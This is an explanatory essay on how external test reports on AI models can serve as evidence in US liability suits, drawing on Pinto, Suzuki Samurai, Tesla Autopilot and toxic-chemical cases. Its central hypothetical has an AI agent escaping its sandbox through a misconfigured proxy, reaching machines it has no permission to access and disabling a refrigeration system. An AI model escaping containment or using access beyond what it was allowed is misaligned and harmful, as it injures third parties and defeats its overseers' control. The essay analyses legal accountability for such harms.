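# External Test Findings on AI Models as Evidence in Liability Claims

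## How a test report can become evidence in a lawsuit

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that built it. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Much of it is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully. The testers usually send the developer a written report of their findings. Some of what they write becomes public, and the rest stays in the testers' and developer's files.

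A test report can become evidence when someone injured by an AI system sues the developer. In the United States, such lawsuits rely mostly on tort law, the largely judge-made law on compensation for wrongful harm, which differs somewhat from state to state. They depend heavily on what the developer knew about the danger and when. A dated, written warning from an outside evaluator who had no part in building the model can settle both points. A report can also help the developer, if the evaluator found nothing alarming or if the developer promptly fixed what the evaluator found.

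Suppose a developer builds an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, and gives an outside evaluator early access in March. The evaluator runs the agent 200 times in a sealed test environment. In 14 runs, the agent escapes through a misconfigured network proxy and sends commands to machines it has no permission to access. On 2 April, the evaluator emails these results to the developer and suggests releasing the agent with network access switched off until someone closes that route. The developer releases the agent unchanged in May. In July, a customer's copy escapes its confinement by the same route, reaches a cold-storage company's control system and turns off the refrigeration, spoiling a warehouse of vaccines. The cold-storage company, which has never bought anything from the developer, sues.

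van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined something close to this. In their version, researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing tort law would already make the developer liable, while warning that there was little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models.

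### What the claimant has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides the claim into the usual elements of duty, breach, causation and injury. The claimant must show that each element is more likely than not to be present.

Duty is rarely hard to establish, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A developer might still argue that a cold-storage company it had never heard of was too remote a victim, and Choi expects that some courts would accept such an argument where a free service injures distant strangers. The April email makes that argument harder to sustain, because the evaluator had told the developer that the agent breaks out of its confinement, and an agent that does so endangers whoever is outside.

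The email is mainly evidence of breach. The jury has to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done after reading it, which could range from warning customers, to making the change the evaluator suggested, to holding the product back. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania drug case in which the court placed that whole range, up to taking a product off the market, within a manufacturer's duty of care. Following industry practice may not protect a developer, because a jury may find the whole industry careless. Choi, however, sees a case for judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their own profession. Under that standard, the cold-storage company would need evidence that developers customarily act on findings like this one.

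A claimant must prove that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its product, caused the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, has argued that this requirement will defeat many claims, because a claimant who proves that a developer should have tested more must also prove that the extra tests would have revealed the problem and changed what the developer did, and the models' workings are too opaque for that. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In failure-to-warn cases, many judges presume that people would have heeded a proper warning. In one well-known decision, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that a judge or jury may infer causation when an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

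A claimant with a delivered report overcomes much of Weil's objection even without such help. The testing took place and the developer received the results, so nobody has to guess what further testing would have shown. The cold-storage company still has to prove that closing the proxy would have kept its refrigeration running, but that is an ordinary engineering dispute.

The claimant must also show proximate cause, which excludes harms too remote or unforeseeable to attribute to the defendant. The developer's argument that nobody could have predicted spoiled vaccines would probably fail because, as Choi explains, the defendant need only have been able to foresee the general nature of the injury, not the precise way it happened. If a third party deliberately misused the model, courts tend not to hold the developer liable unless the misuse was foreseeable, so a report describing that misuse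 would be valuable to the claimant.

The email does not help prove the last element, damage. The spoiled stock is property damage, which negligence law readily compensates. If the agent had only cost the company a week's profits, without damaging any property, many courts would have dismissed the claim however damning the email was.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Notice is information about a hazard that reached the defendant. A claimant uses it to prove actual knowledge, meaning that the defendant in fact knew of the hazard. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a developer gains little by showing that one engineer opened the emailed report and told nobody.

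Suppose instead that no evaluator had tested the developer's agent. A court could still find that the developer had constructive knowledge, which means that the law treats a defendant as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed. American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in the field, expect them to keep up with the science, and presume that they know its findings. If an evaluator had published the same finding about a rival's agent, the cold-storage company could argue that any competent developer would have read it and checked its own agent.

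A manufacturer must test its product as well as read about its risks. In *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Company*, a federal appeals court described an affirmative duty to carry out tests and inspections in proportion to the dangers of a product's intended use. The California Supreme Court has also relied on the principle that a manufacturer is negligent if it failed to run reasonable tests that would have revealed the defect. A developer that ran no escape tests therefore cannot end the case by proving that none of its employees knew about the defect.

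In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article, Rane argues that this matters more for AI than for most products. People's instincts about one another are a poor guide to what a model will do, so whether anyone can foresee a given harm depends largely on how diligently the model's makers have looked for it.

Constructive knowledge is still a weaker basis for a claim. The claimant needs experts to reconstruct what reasonable testing would have found before release, and the developer will answer with its own experts. The developer may also argue, with support from Choi, that reasonable care does not extend to cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. The April email defeats that argument, because once the developer has the result, it no longer matters how advanced the test method was. Punitive damages generally depend on what a company actually knew, so a defendant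 can still benefit somewhat from ignorance. This is the basis for the complaint that liability rewards companies for not testing.

### Product defects and punitive damages

Product liability is the law on harm from defective products. It is often called strict liability, meaning that a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care, although in practice much of it closely resembles negligence. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from the intended design, from design defects and warning defects. Manufacturing defects have little to do with the cold-storage case because every customer received the same agent.

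In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Most American courts also want plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. These standards concern the product rather than its maker's diligence, so in principle a claimant can win without proving that the developer knew of the danger. The evaluator's report is still useful as evidence about the product, because it records 14 escapes in 200 runs and a safer configuration that the developer could have shipped.

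Failure-to-warn claims are different because a manufacturer cannot warn of a risk that nobody could have known about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, Justice Panelli (1991) wrote for the California Supreme Court that even strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge then available. The case concerned an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard, and the ruling allowed the manufacturers to present evidence of what they could have learned from the science of the time.

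Panelli also distinguished negligence from strict liability in a way that fits disagreements between developers and outside testers. If the developer had rerun the evaluator's trials and seen no escapes, it could argue in negligence that a reasonable company may rely on its own results and decide against a warning. Under strict liability it would not have that leeway if the scientific community knew of the danger. One confidential email would hardly show that, so the cold-storage company would also want published work on agents escaping confinement. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, doubted that the distinction had much substance, because under either theory the claimant recovers only if the defendant knew or should have known of the risk.

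Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction for claims against companies, requires malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in knowing disregard of other people's safety, which means being "aware of the probable dangerous consequences" and deliberately failing to avoid them. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. An officer, director or managing agent must also have committed, authorised or later approved the conduct. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

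If the April email went to a junior engineer and stopped there, the developer may well be negligent but escape punitive damages. The claim for punitive damages is much stronger if the head of product read the email and released the agent anyway. Having considered the problem without acting on it is a weak defence. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which had rejected testing as a "complete waste of time." The court ruled that a jury could find that the company had known of the danger and of ways to reduce it, and that its decision to do nothing was wilful disregard for safety. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that defends its release by arguing it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages.

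The US Constitution limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has indicated that courts should uphold few awards of ten or more times the compensation, and that an award of more than four times may be close to the limit. If the vaccines were worth $5 million, an award much above $20 million would be open to challenge.

### Whether AI software is a product

All of the product claims assume that the agent is a product, and courts have not agreed that it is. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, ties product liability to "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*), and software is not obviously tangible. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and reported that the most common answer was that software is a product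 only if it forms part of a physical one. Choi adds that a team continually manages and services an AI system after release, which makes it look more like a service than a finished article.

Rulings since then have leaned somewhat the other way. Ramakrishnan still describes the question as unsettled, but points to recent rulings that treat apps and online platforms as products, and to an early one that treats a chatbot as a product. Judges in the social-media litigation have disagreed. In late 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product claims over certain design features of the platforms, while a state judge in California held that the platforms were not products and let the negligence claims go ahead.

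This makes negligence the safer claim for the cold-storage company, which would plead the product claims alongside it. Negligence would matter even more if the agent had escaped from the developer's own servers in April, before the developer had distributed it to anyone. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability has limited reach in several situations, including this one.

### How the claimant gets the report

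When the cold-storage company files its complaint, it probably does not know that the April email exists, but it may have seen an outside evaluator named in the developer's published safety documentation. That is enough for it to ask about the evaluator's findings if the complaint alleges enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss. The case then enters discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's relevant documents and testimony. In federal court, the material must bear on a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. An outside warning about the behaviour that caused the loss would easily qualify.

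The evaluator is not a party to the suit, but the claimant can serve it with a subpoena, a court-backed order to produce documents or give testimony. The evaluator's copy of the report can be more useful than the developer's because it may come with drafts, raw transcripts of the 14 escapes, and correspondence that shows when the developer received the finding and whether it asked for softer wording. A small nonprofit evaluator can object that the search is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets or confidential research. A judge can then narrow or cancel the subpoena.

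Evaluators commonly sign confidentiality agreements before they receive access to an unreleased model. The developer cannot use such an agreement to keep relevant evidence from the claimant, because a contract between two companies cannot bind a court or create a privilege. Many of these agreements expressly allow disclosure that a court compels. Companies have separately tried to bring outside investigations under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made for legal advice. The developer can often get a protective order that limits who may read the document and what they may do with it. As a result, the claimant's lawyers may hold the document for years while the public, including other people whom the same flaw could injure, never sees it.

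### Hearsay, and the use of a report to show notice

The main obstacle to putting a test report before a jury is hearsay. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed in the U.S. Code (2013), defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. An evaluator's email reporting that an agent escaped 14 times fits this definition if the cold-storage company offers it to prove that the agent escaped 14 times.

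The company can instead offer the email to show that on 2 April someone told the developer that its agent escapes. According to the drafters' note printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, a statement is not hearsay if it matters only because somebody made it. The note gives the example of a dispute over why a car manufacturer had cancelled a dealer's franchise. Customers' letters of complaint could be admitted to show the reason, whether or not the complaints were fair. A developer that received the April email had reason to investigate, even if the evaluator had miscounted. The judge can instruct the jury to consider the email only as evidence of notice, although jurors may find that hard to do.

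The effect of this limitation depends on the claim. Notice is much of what the claimant must prove for breach and punitive damages. But a design-defect claim depends on whether the agent was dangerous, and causation depends on whether the proxy was the way out, so for these the claimant needs the findings admitted as evidence that what they state is true. The simplest solution is to call the evaluator to testify about the tests under oath and face cross-examination.

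The developer's own correspondence may offer another way around the hearsay problem. A party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, and the federal rule extends this to statements the party adopted and to statements by its employees about matters within their jobs. If the developer's security lead forwarded the email with the comment that the evaluator was right and the AI agent got out every time, the comment could come in as proof that the AI agent got out. The finding itself could quite possibly come in too if the developer repeated it as fact in its own safety documentation. A claimant might also try to get the full report admitted by arguing that a paid evaluator spoke as the developer's agent. That argument is weaker the more independent the evaluator was, although independence also makes the report more persuasive.

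### Where the evidence falls short

To help a claimant, a report's finding must concern the hazard that caused the damage. The April email would do little for a patient who received dangerous medical advice from the same model. At most, it would suggest that the developer was generally careless, and the developer's lawyers would ask the judge to keep that from the jury. Even if the claim involves an escape, the developer can dispute whether the finding matches it. The evaluator may have tested an earlier version of the agent, or used prompts that urged it to break out, and the developer will say that the test did not resemble what the customer was running in July.

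The timing of a warning also affects what it can prove. A warning that arrives after the harm cannot show what the developer knew beforehand, though it may still help to prove that the design was dangerous. One that arrives between release and harm may support a claim that the developer should have stopped selling the product. In the Pennsylvania case that Ramakrishnan cites, the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If the evaluator had written in June, the argument would have been about the decision to keep selling the agent rather than the decision to release it.

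The report should also point to a precaution the developer could feasibly have taken. The evaluator's suggestion to switch off network access almost provides a theory of breach by itself. If the report gave only the escape rate, the claimant would have to find a precaution through its own experts or argue that the developer should not have released the agent at all. A jury can accept that last argument, but it would have to weigh any benefit the agent has for other people.

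### When a report or a repair helps the developer

Suppose the evaluator had run its 200 trials and seen no escapes. The developer would offer that report as proof of reasonable care, and hearsay would not be a problem if it used the report only to show why it believed the agent was safe. In the cases Ramakrishnan found where a developer was sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, the developer always claimed to have taken reasonable precautions and never pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A clean result from outsiders supports that claim better than one from the developer's own staff. Rane proposes presumptions about AI harm and lists, among the evidence that could rebut them, independent third-party testing of the model on a representative sample of its real uses.

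A favourable report helps a company most against punitive damages, because a company that sincerely relied on it was not knowingly disregarding a danger. In a negligence claim, the report is persuasive but not conclusive. The claimant will ask how long the evaluator had, what access it received and whether anyone looked for escapes at all, and will get the answers through discovery. Under strict liability for failure to warn, the report may not help much, because liability depends on what scientists knew at the time.

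A prompt repair would also help the developer. If the developer had closed the proxy in April and the agent had then found a different way out in July, the email and the repair would show that the developer listened and acted. The cold-storage company would have to argue that the repair was inadequate, or that one known escape route should have prompted a search for others.

If the developer closes the proxy in August, after the harm, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the claimant from using that change to prove negligence or a defect. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangers. The claimant can still use the change for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the developer denies this. California's courts do not apply the state's equivalent rule to strict product liability. Several federal appeals courts apply the federal rule only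 to the repair itself, so an outside evaluation that the developer orders after the accident to find out what went wrong may be used as evidence against it there.

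## Car makers sued over hazards shown in tests and official warnings

Car makers have fought lawsuits over safety findings for decades. Three of these suits involved findings from the company itself, an independent group and the government, respectively. Ford lost a suit over the Pinto largely because of its own crash tests. A woman injured in a Suzuki Samurai relied mainly on tests by Consumers Union, so her suit is the closest precedent for using an outside evaluation of an AI model as evidence. Tesla lost a suit in 2025 over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. More than a year before the crash, federal crash investigators had urged the company to restrict the system.

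### Ford's crash tests of the Pinto

On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, disfiguring burns. Gray's family and Grimshaw sued Ford and won. The California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), which sets out the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side.

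Ford put the Pinto's fuel tank behind the rear axle, leaving only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space. Exposed bolt heads on the axle's gear housing could pierce the tank if a collision pushed it forward.

Ford crash-tested Pinto prototypes and two finished Pintos, partly to learn whether the design would meet a proposed federal rule. The rule would have required 1972 cars to hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without leaking much fuel, and later cars to do so at 30. The Pinto failed at 21 miles per hour. When a moving barrier struck prototypes from behind, the fuel tank slid forward and was punctured. When a finished Pinto hit a fixed barrier, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment through split seams.

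Ford had also tested safer versions. A Pinto with two reinforcing beams survived a 20-mile-per-hour impact without leaking, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. A rubber bladder inside the tank stopped leaks at 21 miles per hour. The plaintiffs could use the same test programme to prove the danger and to show that Ford had feasible alternatives. According to the cost evidence, Ford could have spent $15.30 a car to make the tank safe when hit by a Galaxie-sized car at 34 to 38 miles per hour, a range that included the likely speed of the crash. There was also evidence that engineers in the industry normally redesigned and retested a prototype that failed such a test, but Ford put the Pinto on sale without a fix.

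At trial, the jury saw a report and a film of crash test 1616, in which a Pinto prototype hit a barrier at 21.5 miles per hour. Ford objected that the filler neck had come off in the test but not in Gray's car. The court rejected this objection because the bolt heads had also punctured the tank in the test, and this was the defect at issue. It ruled that the film and report were evidence of the defect and of Ford's awareness of it.

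A company's own test results often serve both purposes. Ford could hardly deny receiving results it had produced itself, and a company's own statements do not raise the hearsay problem that an outside evaluator's email does.

### From failed tests to punitive damages

The test results proved that somebody at Ford knew of the danger. For punitive damages, Grimshaw also had to show that people with the authority to act on it knew. The main witness was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. Copp testified that Ford's top management knew that the tank could rupture at low speeds and that fixes were cheap, but went ahead with the car to save money. Copp's successor admitted sending the results up the chain of command.

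Internal papers supported this testimony. At a meeting in April 1971, a Ford vice-president and others discussed a report that recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective liners or bladders, which would cost $4 to $8 a car. The opinion gives the expected saving as $20.9 million in one place and $10.9 million where it quotes the report. With either figure, the jury could infer that managers had considered a known remedy and postponed it to save money.

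The plaintiffs' lawyers first met Copp in January 1977, more than four years after the crash, and did not identify Copp to Ford before the testimony. They told the judge privately that a retired Ford employee had reported being under surveillance and suspected a phone tap. Copp testified to having been forced into early retirement for speaking out about safety, while Ford blamed absences and unsatisfactory work. The court let the jury hear Copp's account, partly because firing an executive for advocating safety would suggest that Ford's failure to fix the car was deliberate. An outside evaluator could seldom supply such evidence, because it can testify that it sent a warning but usually doesn't know what managers said to one another after reading it.

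Ford argued that malice meant an intention to injure somebody. The court ruled that conscious disregard of the danger was enough, and Ford knew from the crash tests that the Pinto exposed people to serious injury or death in collisions at 20 to 30 miles per hour.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, on top of about $2.5 million in compensation. The trial judge calculated that the punitive award was 44 times the compensation, found it excessive, and made Grimshaw either accept a reduction to $3.5 million or face the new trial Ford had requested. The appeal court approved the reduced sum, which was about 1.4 times the compensation. Gray's family received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because California did not allow heirs to claim them for a wrongful death.

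Ford complained that even $3.5 million far exceeded the fines for selling defective cars, which federal law capped at $800,000 for a related series of offences. The court thought punitive damages had to be substantial because the fines were so small. Proving malice would be harder for a claimant today than it was for Grimshaw. The court approved the trial judge's refusal to require clear and convincing evidence of malice, but California has since adopted that standard.

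### Official evidence and the Pinto myth

Official warnings contributed almost nothing to the verdict. When a Ford engineer defended the Pinto's record by citing a company press release, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked a question that quoted a government report describing three fires at one rental agency as a "clear and present hazard to all Pinto owners." The judge told the jurors to disregard the question. The lawyer should have asked permission before mentioning other Pinto fires.

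Ford also tried to introduce accident statistics from the Washington State Patrol to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to injure or kill people by fire, but the judge excluded them. The appeal court agreed that the sample was small, the field reports were unreliable and the figures included Pintos that Ford had since modified. An AI developer that responds to an alarming test result with data showing little harm in real use should expect similar questions about that data.

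The evidence at trial differed from the later, famous story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burned customers than to fix the Pinto. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of this story is wrong. The calculation comes from a paper that two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote in 1973, after Gray's crash, as part of Ford's case to federal regulators against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The paper covered American cars in general rather than the Pinto, and it used the regulators' own figure for the cost of a death. Ford said on appeal that the trial judge had excluded the paper. The court did not dispute this, but noted that Copp had testified about Ford's practice of weighing lives against costs.

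Schwartz also found that rear-end fires in Pintos had killed far fewer people than the hundreds claimed in popular accounts. His count was 27, according to a WardsAuto article correcting the publication's earlier reference to exploding Pintos. Schwartz considered the Pinto's overall fire record ordinary for a small car, though somewhat worse than average for fires after rear-end collisions.

That last point concerns the kind of crash that killed Gray. Schwartz's criticism is a reason to be cautious about treating a failed test as proof that a product is far more dangerous than its rivals, but it does not change what Ford's engineers saw at 21 miles per hour. A jury could still reasonably find that Ford knew of a serious danger and had a cheap way to reduce it.

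### Consumers Union's tests of the Suzuki Samurai

In 1988, Consumers Union published a study of the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, in its magazine *Consumer Reports*. On 11 February 1990, Kathryn Rodriguez was severely injured as a passenger in a Samurai that ran off a Missouri highway, hit the dirt bank of a cemetery driveway and rolled over. She and the driver said that the car had returned to the road, crossed the centre line and rolled when the driver turned sharply to correct. Suzuki said that the bank had thrown the car into the air and that the car never got back to the road. Consumers Union had tested sudden avoidance manoeuvres, so its findings fitted the accident only if the jury believed Rodriguez's account.

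Rodriguez won at trial twice. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed the first judgment in 1996 because the trial judge had kept out evidence that the driver had been drinking and had not told the jury that punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence. At the second trial, the jury put 99.85% of the fault on Suzuki and awarded $25 million in compensation and $11.9 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the compensation to $20 million.

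In the court's opinion on the second appeal of *Rodriguez v. Suzuki Motor Corp*, Limbaugh (1999) wrote that Rodriguez relied mainly on the Consumers Union study and on two engineers who had personally tested the Samurai for independent companies under government contracts. The study and the engineers' evidence indicated that the vehicle's centre of gravity was too high for the narrow distance between its wheels, and that it had the worst rollover safety margin of any sport utility vehicle tested.

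Rodriguez used these findings mainly to prove that the Samurai was defective. Her product-liability claim required proof that the car was unreasonably dangerous, and her negligence claim required proof that it was not reasonably safe. Because the study appeared two years before the crash, it could also have alerted Suzuki to the problem in time to warn owners. It came too late to show what Suzuki knew when it designed the car.

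The engineers helped Rodriguez because, unlike the magazine, they could explain their tests in court and answer Suzuki's questions. The court's two main evidence rulings dealt with Suzuki's ability to attack her case. They did not settle whether a plaintiff may give the jury a magazine's test report itself as proof of the facts if the defendant objects.

### Government reports that helped Suzuki

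Official findings supported Suzuki. Consumer groups had petitioned the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to recall the Samurai. The agency investigated, ordered no recall and criticised Consumers Union's test method, which it said "cannot be linked to real-world crash avoidance needs." It found the Samurai's stability measurement well within the normal range for its type and its record on the road comparable to that of most sport utility vehicles. A British government laboratory reached similar conclusions in 1988. The opinion at one point gives the date of the agency's criticism as 1998, but The Auto Channel's *Appellate Court Overturns Jury Verdict Against Suzuki* (1999), a Suzuki press release, gives it as 1988.

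The trial judge excluded the government reports as hearsay. The Missouri Supreme Court held that this error required a new trial. A Missouri statute allowed properly authenticated records of federal offices into evidence, and the court read it to cover officials' opinions and conclusions as well as facts. It added that federal courts routinely admit such reports for both claimants and defendants.

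The court thought that excluding the reports had badly hurt Suzuki. The jury knew that the agency had never ordered a recall but did not know why, and Rodriguez's side had suggested that Suzuki had applied political pressure. Suzuki's expert could criticise Consumers Union's method, but Rodriguez's lawyer had emphasised the expert's large fee. The court considered a government agency with no stake in the lawsuit far more credible.

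Government evaluators of AI may have the same advantage over nonprofit ones. A court that accepts their work as an official investigation can admit the findings as proof of the facts without testimony from the testers. A report from a foreign evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could be harder to admit in an American state court. The Missouri court did not decide whether the British report was admissible on this basis, but said the question was harder because no similar statute covered it.

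The court allowed both 1988 government reports for another purpose, whether or not they were correct: to show that two governments had given Suzuki reasons to think the Samurai was safe. This was relevant because Rodriguez had to prove that Suzuki showed complete indifference to safety or consciously disregarded it. The same reasoning would let a claimant use the April email to show notice. Reports from 1996 and 1997 could not show what Suzuki believed before the 1990 crash, but the court held that they were admissible as evidence about the vehicle or the test method.

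One of Rodriguez's experts, Andrzej Nalecz, had simulated the accident on a computer and found that the Samurai rolled over but a Jeep Wrangler did not. He had earlier written memos calling the simulation program "practically unusable" for studying modern vehicles and, a year later, "practically worthless." The trial judge accepted that Nalecz had since fixed the problems and stopped Suzuki from asking about the memos. The Missouri Supreme Court also faulted this decision, saying that Suzuki should have had the chance to challenge Nalecz's explanation. AI evaluators who write candidly to colleagues about the weaknesses of their methods may likewise have to explain those messages to a jury.

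The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Minutes of June 1, 1999* (1999) show that five judges joined Limbaugh and one dissented. The decision overturned Rodriguez's second verdict, and she faced a third trial unless the two sides settled. The published tests had persuaded a jury, but Suzuki also sued Consumers Union over them for disparaging the Samurai. After years of litigation, they settled that case in 2004 without any payment.

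### Federal warnings about Tesla's Autopilot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

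By then, Tesla had received an official warning. In September 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other car makers prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot in conditions they were not designed for, and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The Board investigates crashes but cannot order a company to change its products. The road-safety regulator, which can order recalls, had closed its investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect, so Tesla could also point to a favourable official finding.

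The Board's recommendations closely matched the claims that reached the jury. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, the alleged design defects were that Autopilot let drivers switch it on in unsafe conditions and did not adequately monitor their attention. Marquette Law School explains that Judge Beth Bloom let the first claim go to trial because a jury could find Autopilot defective if it worked on roads it was not designed to handle, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. A warning this specific would be strong evidence of notice. It would also help rebut Tesla's argument that the driver was to blame, because investigators had told the company to expect inattentive drivers.

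Even so, it is uncertain how much the verdict shows about the effect of an official warning in court. A federal statute bars the use of the Board's crash reports in damages suits, and it is unclear how much the jurors learned about its recommendations by other means. According to WSHB, the claim for punitive damages depended on whether Tesla's public statements and marketing had suggested that Autopilot could safely do more than it could. The jury heard statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, which Tesla later complained had misled the jurors (Electrek, 2026).

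The jurors also heard about other Autopilot crashes. Earlier accidents can put a company on notice, much as a written warning can, if they are similar enough to the one in dispute. According to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla objected that the other crashes had nothing to do with McGee's. Tesla also argued that a reckless driver's crash did not show that the company itself had recklessly disregarded human life.

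In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School (2025), Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment in its favour or, otherwise, to order a new trial or change the award. She refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence had "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla indicated at the time that it would appeal. The punitive award was nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which leaves it open to constitutional challenge. Tesla has also claimed that an agreement made before the trial limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive award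 from $200 million to a little under $130 million if it were applied to Tesla's share alone.

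## Toxic chemicals and the argument that liability rewards not testing

In 1997, two American law professors argued that makers of toxic chemicals can reduce their legal risk by not finding out whether their products are harmful. Similarly, Grimshaw's lawyers would have had far less evidence to show the jury if Ford had never crash-tested the Pinto. If AI developers can also reduce their legal risk by not testing, the prospect of lawsuits could discourage the evaluations that claimants would later want to use.

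### How ignorance can protect a manufacturer

Someone who develops cancer after 20 years of handling a solvent will usually find it much harder to prove the cause than someone whose car caught fire, because cancer has many causes. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, explained that such a claimant needs research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of illness at all. Individual claimants can rarely pay for this research, and government laboratories test few chemicals. By 1987, the US government had run animal cancer studies on only 308 substances. The manufacturer knows what is in its product and could test it more easily than anyone else. But if nobody does the research, the claim will probably fail, however careless the manufacturer was.

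Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance" and described a matching "penalty for knowledge." A company that tests voluntarily may discover a hazard, and claimants' lawyers can then use the results. Some courts protect a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art research, but others do not, and claimants usually choose where to sue. If the court finds the testing slightly inadequate, the company loses this protection and has also supplied evidence against itself.

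Some uncertainty about a chemical's effects is nobody's fault. For example, researchers would need about six million rodents to show that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Wagner complained that courts hold both kinds of uncertainty against claimants, although manufacturers could easily resolve the second kind.

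Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Pierce (1998), in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, summarised her reasoning but criticised her remedy. Berger argued that causation decides most mass lawsuits over toxic substances and that claimants can rarely prove it, so companies can sell poorly tested products and keep quiet about known dangers with little fear of having to pay.

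### The chemicals nobody tested

Wagner's main evidence was a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The survey found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 commercial chemicals outside the main regulated groups. The figure was 25% for drug ingredients and 38% for pesticide ingredients, two groups that usually need official approval before sale. Among the unregulated chemicals, those produced at a million pounds a year or more had been tested no more than the rest. In 1997, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* reported that the simplest safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce.

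The survey suggests that the threat of lawsuits had not produced much testing by itself. It does not show that lawsuits had reduced testing, because companies had other reasons not to test. By the mid-1990s, a cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical, customers rarely noticed whether a company had done one, and competitors could use the results for free. Wagner blamed markets and regulators as well as courts, and acknowledged that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms.

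The asbestos litigation shows that ignorance does not always protect a manufacturer. By 1987, claimants had filed an estimated 33,000 to 50,000 cases against asbestos producers. Many claimants could not have proved which company's asbestos had made them ill, and Ramakrishnan notes that courts responded by radically relaxing the usual requirements for proving causation. A manufacturer that chooses not to test therefore still risks liability if someone else does the research or judges change the rules.

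### Making companies pay for failing to test

Berger proposed that claimants should no longer have to prove causation. They would win by showing that they had been exposed to a substance, that they had an illness it might cause, and that the company had carelessly failed to test it or warn about it. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the substance could not have caused the illness or that something else did. Wagner's proposal was similar, but would have protected companies from suit if they had tested a product thoroughly and found it safe.

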